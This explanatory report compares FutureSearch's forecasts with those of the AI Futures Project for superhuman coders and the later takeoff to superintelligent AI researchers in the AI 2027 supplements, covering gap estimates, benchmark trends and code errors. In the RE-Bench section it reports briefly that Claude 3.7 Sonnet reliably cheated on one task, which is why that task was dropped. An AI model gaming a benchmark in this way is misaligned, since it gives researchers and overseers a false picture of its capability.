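# FutureSearch's forecasts in the AI 2027 timelines and takeoff supplements

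## Who made the forecasts, by what method, and what dates they gave

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, released the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, an American AI company automates its own programming in March 2027, uses the automated programmers to speed up its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, according to the project's *About Us* page, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

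Two of the research supplements to the AI 2027 story deal with dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) estimates when a company will first have an AI that codes better than its best engineer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly AI would improve from there. Both also include forecasts from people at a company called FutureSearch, who expected each step to take longer.

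Those slower forecasts were unlikely to change the story. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland recalled that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came fairly late in the project, when changing the scenario's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff work helped space out the milestones in the plot, but Lifland said the forecasts were otherwise mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

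### The forecasters

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded FutureSearch in August 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Schwarz. In its press release on AI 2027, FutureSearch (2025) described itself as a startup that uses AI to make the best human forecasters more accurate. By July 2026 the emphasis had shifted to AI forecasters themselves, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses the company as an example of what they can do.

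According to a later FutureSearch blog post, five people from the organization studied the AI 2027 models: Schwarz, Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Tolga Bilge and Sergio Abriola. Schwarz had been chief technology officer of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and had built Google's internal prediction market. Liptay had been director of forecasting at Metaculus and chief financial officer of Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting firm. FutureSearch's staff page also lists Liptay as a Superforecaster, the title Good Judgment gives to the most accurate people in its tournaments.

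Bilge holds the same title. *Team achievements*, a page kept by the competitive forecasting group Samotsvety, lists Bilge's Brier score on the site Good Judgment Open as 0.164, compared with a median of 0.254 on the same questions. A Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. Bilge was also a professional forecaster for the platform INFER in 2023 and forecasts for the Swift Centre.

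Lifland is also on the Samotsvety team, has a Brier score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301, and ranked first of all time on INFER, so the disagreement is not simply between professional forecasters and AI enthusiasts. A good record on tournament questions, which mostly resolve within months, is only modest evidence of skill at predicting when a technology that may be eight years away will arrive.

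On the AI Futures side, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the timelines forecasts, and Kokotajlo and Lifland made the takeoff forecasts. Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and interned part-time at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, co-wrote the timelines supplement but not the scenario. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, led the scenario but has no column in the timelines table.

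### The milestones

The timelines supplement forecasts one event, the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman coder as an AI system that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 copies.

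The definition covers writing and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth running. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, includes that skill. It does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number. Kokotajlo and Lifland place the following milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, above the best human researcher by twice the distance, on a log scale, between the best and median researchers at the company. If the best researcher were worth four median ones (two doublings), the superintelligent researcher would be worth sixteen of the best (four doublings). The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, requires a comparable lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

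The takeoff supplement first estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed stock of computers. It then shortens that time using an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than without. A multiplier of 5 means one week with AI help achieves as much as five weeks without it.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

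FutureSearch's date for the superhuman coder comes from the supplement's benchmarks-and-gaps model. The model estimates when AI will max out a hard test of research engineering, then adds the time needed for everything the test leaves out.

The test is RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. One task is to write faster low-level GPU code, and another is to fine-tune a language model. Scores rise continuously with the quality of the solution. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI result, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with repeated attempts, was about 0.6. Lifland and colleagues dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed at it by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They count the other five as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human runs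 and is roughly what they think the best human would score.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time, with an assumed ceiling of around 2.0, and the curve crossed 1.5 during 2026. The simulation uses an interval that each forecaster sets by judgement, with the curve as one consideration, rather than the curve itself. Lifland and FutureSearch share an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's is much narrower, from August 2025 to November 2026.

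An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from replacing an engineer, because the tasks are short and self-contained and come with a scoring function that the AI can check at any time. The model names seven remaining gaps. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so the AI has to cross them in order:

1. Time horizon: software projects that take a human about a month, with 80% reliability.
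2. Engineering complexity: the same, but in codebases of more than 500,000 lines.
3. Feedback loops: the same, without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of the goal.
4. Parallel projects: several codebases that have to work together.
5. Specialization: the exact projects that AI companies pursue.
6. Cost and speed: all of this at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many copies as there are engineers.
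7. Other gaps: whatever the first six have missed.

The forecasters estimate the size of each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. For most gaps they give an 80% interval, which the simulation turns into a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of large values. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, so an interval of 1 to 36 months has a median of 6. For Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon gap, the simulation instead calculates the size from the AI's time horizon when RE-Bench saturates, the horizon it needs, and the time each doubling of the horizon takes.

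The simulation draws the seven gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one of these capabilities proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. The correlation widens the spread of the total without changing the median of any single gap, since large gaps tend to occur together instead of being offset by small ones. This helps explain why several of the intervals run past 2050.

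Next the model converts 2024-months into calendar time. AI tools already speed up AI research a little and will presumably do so more as they improve. The simulation therefore raises the pace of algorithmic progress from a small boost at RE-Bench saturation (5% to 60% over the 2024 pace) to the full multiplier from a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for that multiplier was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The model attributes only half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to computing power, which these speedups do not affect, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress only doubles the overall pace.

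Two assumptions instead push the forecast later. If superhuman coders have not arrived by about 2028, the research workforce grows more slowly, and from 2029 computing power grows at half its earlier rate because investment cannot keep rising as it has. The final step subtracts between a week and six months from the forecast, since benchmarks measure released models and companies have better ones in-house.

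### The dates

The simulation produces a "within-model" forecast, which assumes no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. Each forecaster then gave an "all-things-considered" forecast that accounts for these possibilities. Lifland and Jurkovic also ran a simpler model, which extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder.

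| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | none given | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

*Median year for the first superhuman coder, as of April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets.*

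The model dates from Lifland and FutureSearch are about three years apart, not four as the table's whole years suggest. Lifland's date was December 2028, and Schwarz gives FutureSearch's as January 2032 in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. Schwarz puts FutureSearch's all-things-considered median at November 2033 and explains that outside factors, such as government intervention, pushed it back by about a year, but the two FutureSearch medians are 22 months apart.

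According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median was early 2028 by the time the scenario was published. It had been 2027 when work on the scenario began.

The scenario is set in 2027, though nobody's final median was that early, partly because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has its most likely single year (the mode) well before its median, the year with even odds on either side. For example, a forecaster can have a median of 2032 and still find 2027 about as likely as any other particular year. Lifland and colleagues say that all the model-based forecasts have 2027 as one of the most likely years, and Schwarz agrees on FutureSearch's behalf.

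### How independent the estimates were

The reported number of people behind "FutureSearch" varies. The table of results lists three forecasters and the table of gap sizes lists two. The takeoff supplement lists four, which matches the four people AI Futures Project thanks by name. Schwarz counts five: two full-time forecasters, two contractors and Schwarz. The numbers most likely differ because not everyone answered every question. Still, the 2032 date depends heavily on two people's estimates of the gap sizes.

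It is also unclear how their two sets of answers were combined. FutureSearch's interval for the feedback-loops gap is 1.7 to 58 months, which would give a median of about 10 months under the lognormal rule, but the published median is 18.3 months. Averaging the two people's answers separately for the median and for each end of the interval could explain the mismatch, though this is a guess.

AI Futures Project credits FutureSearch with "independent forecasting", which describes some of the inputs but not the structure of the models. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models to the FutureSearch group in person in Berkeley, and the group then made what FutureSearch calls "our own adaptations". Schwarz acknowledges that AI Futures produced the method, and that FutureSearch "adopted" it and used AI Futures' published code to test different assumptions. Bilge is also listed as a reviewer of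 the scenario's text and shares a forecasting team with Lifland, who reviewed Schwarz's post.

FutureSearch's own work was estimating the size of the gaps and making the final adjustment for outside events. It gave no forecast from the time-horizon model, so all its dates depend on the list of seven gaps.

It follows that the three forecasters' agreement on 2027 as a likely year is weak evidence. If the structure is wrong, all of them are wrong together. The disagreement is more informative, because so much else is held constant. Lifland and FutureSearch start from the same forecast for RE-Bench, so the three years between their model dates must come from what happens after saturation. Most of that is the gaps: FutureSearch's medians add up to about 75 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Lifland's to about 43. (Adding medians is only a rough guide to the median of the total.)

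### Criticisms that reach every user of the model

One objection is that people are poor judges of what a task requires, and when AI has closed the gaps on earlier lists of this kind, new ones have tended to appear. Lifland replied that with most earlier benchmarks it was clearer in advance that solving them would leave AI far from general ability, but he granted that chess, which people once took for a test of general intelligence, should make forecasters cautious. Critics also said the list omits the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland answered that superhuman coding does not seem to need much of this ability, and that AI already has it to some extent.

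The first objection seems to have some force against all of these forecasters, but less against FutureSearch. The seventh gap is meant to cover what the list has missed, and FutureSearch gave it nearly 15 months, while Lifland gave it 5.5 and Jurkovic 3. This is still a guess about the size of an unknown. The other gaps are also hard to check because, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmarks that could show when AI crosses them do not exist yet.

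In the longest public critique of the timelines model, a computational physicist worked through the code with Lifland's and Jurkovic's parameters but did not examine FutureSearch's inputs. The physicist's criticisms of the model's structure also apply to FutureSearch's forecast, including that the simulation never uses the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

In December 2025, Lifland and colleagues disclosed a mistake in the code for the step that speeds up progress along the way. They had meant to grow only the part of the multiplier above 1, since a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI, but the code grew the whole multiplier. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway through the gaps it should have been 1 + 0.1 × √75, or about 1.87, but the code gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or about 3.06. After averaging with computing power, AI progress was roughly twice the 2024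 rate instead of the intended rate of about 1.4 times.

The error made the model's median date for superhuman coders about nine months too early. Their note does not mention FutureSearch's date. If FutureSearch ran its gap sizes through the same code, as Schwarz's account suggests, then January 2032 was also too early, perhaps by more than nine months, because the inflated speedup would have had more time to act over a longer path. This is an inference, and it depends on which multiplier FutureSearch used. The supplement lists multipliers for Lifland and Jurkovic but not for FutureSearch. The AI Futures Project has since become less optimistic about this step for reasons beyond the bug. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaces both supplements, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it projects smaller speedups along the way.

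## Why FutureSearch expected superhuman coders later

Lifland and colleagues published each forecaster's estimates gap by gap, so it is possible to see where FutureSearch's extra years come from.

| Gap | FutureSearch | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) |
| Engineering complexity | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
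| Feedback loops | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
| Parallel projects | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) |
| Specialization | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) |
| Cost and speed | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) |
| Other gaps | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
| Sum of medians | 74.6 | 42.5 | 32.6 |

*Median months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, with 80% intervals in brackets.*

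FutureSearch expected AI to close the time-horizon gap, meaning it could manage month-long projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests, a little sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. But it expected every other gap to take longer. Its estimates for those gaps add up to 61.9 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic.

Schwarz identifies four gaps as the cruxes of the disagreement. FutureSearch expected each to take longer to close than AI Futures did: 8 months longer for large codebases, 14 for work without feedback, 7 for cost and speed, and 10 for unforeseen difficulties. The "AI Futures" figures in that comparison match the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians.

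The sums are only a rough guide to the model's results, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians when the estimates have long tails. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 4 or 10 months. Each has a median of 4, so the medians sum to 8. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 5, 5, 8, 11, 11, 14, 14 and 20, and their median is 11. If the gaps are always short, middling or long together, the totals are 2, 8 and 20, and their median is 8. The model's correlation of 0.7 lies between these cases, so its median total is probably somewhat higher than the sum of its medians.

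Several of FutureSearch's published medians are higher than those of lognormal curves with the same intervals. If the simulation built FutureSearch's curves from the intervals alone, as it did for most of Lifland's and Jurkovic's gaps, the medians it used for FutureSearch add up to only about 55 months.

### The starting point: RE-Bench and time horizons

All these estimates count from the day AI saturates RE-Bench, meaning it reaches an average score of 1.5. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. The best score a year earlier was 0.61. At the same pace, the score would have passed 1.5 in about September 2026, but no published result seems to confirm this. Saturation around then would fall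 inside all three forecasters' intervals, though near the end of Jurkovic's.

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters how strongly various test results would indicate a coming acceleration in AI progress. Both groups thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench would be weak evidence, since many of them expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027 anyway.

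A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May, it added a warning to its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

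On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do jobs that would take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

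The time-horizon gap closes when an AI can do tasks that take a person about a month (160 hours) with 80% reliability. If Astra's work-week figure is for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is about five times shorter, as METR found in 2025, then Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours. Getting from 8 hours to 160 takes a little over four doublings, or about 16 months at the current pace. That is between FutureSearch's estimate of 12.7 months and Lifland's of 18, but the inputs are too rough to tell which is more accurate.

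The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so part of the earlier growth in horizons required little improvement in AI ability. Frontier models are now past that range.

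### Large codebases

To close the engineering-complexity gap, an AI has to change more than 20,000 lines of code in files that total more than 500,000. Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as another trend to extrapolate. In METR's tasks, the number of lines involved grows roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. The milestone requires changing twice as many lines in files with 25 times as many lines in total. Lifland counted this as a fourfold increase overall, or two doublings at about three months each. Lifland then halved the resulting six months because nothing else about the task gets harder at this step.

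FutureSearch thought that changes on this scale were different in kind from the small jobs the trend is based on. A good RE-Bench solution involves changing about 250 lines. If AI companies need a new way of training for very large changes, they may also need examples of good ones, and FutureSearch wrote that generating these artificially could be "a huge challenge". The forecasters also doubted that AI would take only four months to learn to handle ten times as many lines. In their reasoning, they referred to 100,000 lines, a fifth of the published requirement. The milestone may have changed after they made their estimate, in which case they might have given a longer one for the final version.

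Tests on large codebases have mostly involved small changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real issues from two open-source projects, one with 100,000 lines of code and the other with 8 million. The human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

Evidence from inside AI companies is more telling, since their codebases are presumably large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes coding agents as especially good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This counts against the idea that size alone stops AI from navigating a codebase, which favors Lifland and Jurkovic. But it doesn't resolve FutureSearch's main worry, because finding a fault in a large codebase is a much smaller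 job than rewriting 20,000 lines of it without breaking the rest.

### Work without tests or clear specifications

The biggest crux is how well AI can work without a score to guide it, and FutureSearch's best evidence on this came from RE-Bench. AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and checking the score again, which they couldn't do without one. FutureSearch granted that an AI able to saturate RE-Bench and cross the earlier gaps would probably be about as good as humans at working without a score. But it would still have to work out the unclear and changing goals of dozens of colleagues and remember the trade-offs between them.

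Schwarz also argues that if a task takes a human six months, researchers training an AI to do it may need about that long just to produce examples or check the results. This argument is persuasive only if AI has to learn long tasks from complete examples.

Lifland expected AI skills to carry over from shorter, clearer work. An AI that can finish a month-long project has already learned to work without constant feedback, because such a project involves many small decisions that no test covers. But Lifland admitted to having "consistently been surprised" by how much faster AI improves on easily checked benchmarks than in practical use.

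Both Lifland and Jurkovic started from best-of-K, a method in which an AI makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The method needs a scoring function, so its benefit on RE-Bench gives some idea of how much feedback helps. Jurkovic put that benefit at 4 to 8 months of progress and guessed that it was a third of the whole gap, for a total of 12 to 24 months. About half of that gap would already have closed by the time AI could do very long projects, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic also compared METR's "messier" tasks with its cleaner ones and found AI performance on them 7 to 15 months behind. The published median is nevertheless 3 months. Jurkovic thought that training on easily checked tasks might generalize well, but that one consideration would have to justify a large reduction, and the rest of the reasoning supports a figure between Lifland's and FutureSearch's.

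Most later evidence supports FutureSearch on the size of the problem. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, usually for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside a rejection rate for human-written changes. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, though success rates rose between January and July 2026.

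METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another, models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. These results are limited evidence on this crux, because deciding what is worth testing is closer to a superhuman AI researcher's job than to a superhuman coder's.

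Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure how far real work lags behind benchmarks. At 80% success, METR's method would imply time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own researchers' tasks, and 41 times as long as those Google reports. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each puts real work about 18 months behind the benchmark. The model splits this lag into four gaps (engineering complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects and specialization). FutureSearch's median estimates for the four add up to 33.7 months, Lifland's to 12.1 and Jurkovic's to 7.6. By this rough measure, Lifland's total was somewhat too low and FutureSearch's was much too high.

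The figure could be wrong in either direction. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from an index of benchmark scores. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If this continues, the lag will grow and FutureSearch's estimate will look more accurate.

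### Cost and speed

For this gap, the forecasters estimated how long it would take to go from an AI that does the work at human cost and speed to the required 30 copies per engineer, each working at 30 times human speed.

Schwarz says that FutureSearch expected the cost of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to fall about 10-fold a year. The supplement has three calculations from the group:

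- If cost has to fall 30-fold and the extra speed comes with it, a 50-fold annual fall closes the gap in 10.5 months.
- If the AI starts at human cost but is already five times faster, the required improvement is 180-fold. FutureSearch says that this takes about 29 months at 10-fold a year, though the exact figure is 27.
- If the AI starts at human cost and speed, it needs a 900-fold improvement, which takes about three years at 10-fold a year. FutureSearch considered this too conservative.

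The group's median of 13.5 months is near the optimistic end. At 10-fold a year, even the 30-fold reduction would take almost 18 months, so the published median is shorter than Schwarz's explanation implies.

Lifland relied on an Epoch analysis in which the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold, or 200-fold for trends starting in 2024. Models can also learn to do the same task with fewer tokens. The cost of a given RE-Bench score differed 10-fold between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four months apart, which is equivalent to 1,000-fold a year, though Lifland thought that pair was unusual. In Jurkovic's own examples, the decline was about 10-fold a year, the same as FutureSearch's rate. Jurkovic still estimated 6 months, partly because the first AI with the necessary skill might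 be cheap from the start.

In December 2025 Lifland found a mistake in this reasoning. The original calculation used speed and cost, but the target is speed and number of copies. Speed is worth more than copies, because 30 people usually can't finish a job 30 times as fast as one. Lifland assumed that a 30-fold increase in speed is worth a 30²-fold increase in copies, so the full requirement is 30 × 30², or 27,000 times as much parallel labor. The RE-Bench trend would reach that in about 0.7 years and the Epoch trend in about 1.9. The geometric mean of the two is 14 months, which is double Lifland's original median and almost the same as FutureSearch's, so most of the disagreement over cost and speed disappears.

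Epoch's price trends may not apply to the work of a superhuman coder, because they come mostly from benchmarks of short questions rather than long projects. Falling costs also do not guarantee faster work, although METR finds that agents are already several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. The target of thirty copies per engineer running around the clock would be 90. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the number of agents depends on how many the researchers can supervise, not only on how many the company can afford.

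### Unknown gaps

The supplement does not really explain FutureSearch's 14.7 months for the last gap, because the rationale is a word-for-word copy of the one for feedback loops. This looks like an editing mistake, but the forecasters may also have had the same problems in mind for both gaps, in which case they counted some of them twice.

Schwarz's later explanation is that agents may be bad at working together. Even on a well-defined job, such as speeding up GPU code, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with FutureSearch's estimate for parallel projects. The group thought that handling several codebases that have to work together would probably be easy for AI by then, and allowed only two months for it.

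An AI that has crossed the first six gaps already does the exact projects that AI companies pursue, without tests or clear instructions, at the required speed and in the required numbers. That is nearly the definition of a superhuman coder, so the number for the remaining gap should be small. FutureSearch's higher figure makes more sense as an allowance for the possibility that the earlier milestones are poorly defined, so that an AI could pass them and still fail at the real job.

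Evidence about an unknown obstacle can only be indirect. Researchers at OpenAI increasingly run four or more agents at once, including agents started by other agents, so some coordination already works. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, found AI capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. METR's findings make a long delay from unforeseen causes somewhat less likely, but people still direct the work at these companies, and poor coordination among agents would do the most damage once people stopped directing it.

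## How fast progress would go after superhuman coders

A superhuman coder can carry out any experiment, but people still have to decide which experiments to run. In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how quickly AI would take over that job too, and how far it would then surpass people. They assume that superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that computing power for training stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose some of the inputs, and they describe the overall forecast as closer to Kokotajlo's view than Lifland's.

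### Human-only time

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has a top researcher's judgment, so the step takes no time. They give a 25% chance that the AI lacks only some skills it could learn in new training environments, which people would need about two years to build. They give a 30% chance that this training also needs more computing power than the company has, so people would first have to make the algorithms more efficient. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing far more data than a human to learn something new. Each of the last two cases would take people about five years. Excluding the first case, their combined estimate is 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10.

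For the step to a superintelligent AI researcher, the takeoff supplement uses a formula for diminishing returns. It assumes that AI research has accumulated about 10 years' worth of work when AI first matches the company's median researcher, and that humans alone would need 5 more years to get AI to match the best one. That would raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is by definition twice as large on a log scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which would take humans another 19 years of work.

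The formula magnifies small disagreements. If people needed 1 year instead of 5 to get from the median researcher to the best, the next step would take 2.3 years, and if they needed 25 years, it would take nearly 400 years.

### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but overall software progress only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from using computers better. For example, the company could use all of them for its most urgent project, or catch bugs before they ruin a run.

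The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for superhuman AI researchers, which the takeoff supplement considers too high. It relies on surveys instead. Suppose everyone at the company works 30 times faster but has the same computers, so there is a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Using informal polls, the supplement estimates that people would then make 22% as much progress per hour of thought as before, for an overall speedup of about 7. (Its formula gives 26%, or nearly 8.) Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the speedup by 3, and making all of them as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. But the workers would be copies with the same blind spots, which roughly halves the total, to 26. A calculation from a separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies gave 24, so the supplement settles on 25.

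The estimate for the superintelligent AI researcher draws on a survey of eight people who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much better the best researchers are than the median researcher at research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The typical answer was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, or about 10 times better, which makes the multiplier 250.

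These multipliers are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders comes from a method they rejected for the next milestone. Their simulation also does not account for uncertainty in any of the multipliers.

To get calendar time, the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially as the work proceeds. At a constant 25, 19 human-only years would take about nine months. With the multiplier rising from 25 to 250, they take:

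(19 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

This is a little under four months, for an average speedup of 64.

### FutureSearch's estimates

| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| Date of superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | October 2027 (March 2027 to April 2029) |
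| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, human-only | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) |
| The same step in calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) | none given |

*Medians with 80% intervals, assuming superhuman coders in March 2027. FutureSearch's figures for the step to a superintelligent AI researcher also assume a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.*

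FutureSearch expected the step to a superintelligent AI researcher to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, even though its estimate of how long humans alone would need was shorter than theirs. Its forecasters predicted that the step would take one year, but applying the multipliers of 25 and 250 to their human-only estimate of 11.5 years gives only 0.18 calendar years, or about nine weeks.

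FutureSearch therefore seems to have expected a much smaller speedup from AI research, about 11.5-fold on average instead of 64-fold. If the multiplier still grew tenfold during the step, it would have to start at about 4.5, which is lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland assign even to a superhuman coder. This estimate is inferred from medians, and FutureSearch published no multipliers to check it against. But the low ends of the intervals imply a 17.5-fold speedup (1.75 human-only years against 0.1 calendar years) and the high ends a 13-fold speedup (27 against 2.1), both also well below 64-fold.

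The forecasters may also have been thinking of delays that extra research labor cannot shorten, such as training runs. Or they may have doubted that a company would use its AI this way. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch argues that a fast takeoff needs at least one leading company to put most of its resources into AI for its own use. Among the five companies it covered, it found a new, heavy focus on speeding up research only at Anthropic, which it considered the most likely to slow down for safety.

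Other forecasters have had similar doubts about the speedup. In a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These medians rose only to 20.5% and 18% when respondents assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The near deadline probably lowered the answers, and the question counted growth in computing power as well as better software. Assuming that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

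FutureSearch predicted slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland at the median, but considered a long stall much less likely. Its upper bound for the step was 2.1 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's published upper bound is 56 years, which is probably a misprint for 5.6. Their 380 human-only years convert to about 5.9, and their table gives 2034 as the upper end for this milestone. Much of their long tail comes from the diminishing-returns formula, which FutureSearch may not have used.

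These forecasts come from only four FutureSearch forecasters for the first step and three for the second, and the supplement doesn't include their reasoning. The forecasters gave no estimate for the last step, to artificial superintelligence, so FutureSearch has no date to compare with Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2028.

FutureSearch's forecasters were also answering under a condition they thought unlikely, that superhuman coders would arrive in March 2027. Such an early arrival would mean that AI research was easier than they had expected, and they may have shortened their estimates for the later steps to match. Their estimates for a takeoff in the 2030s could be longer, or they could be shorter because the company would have more computers by then.

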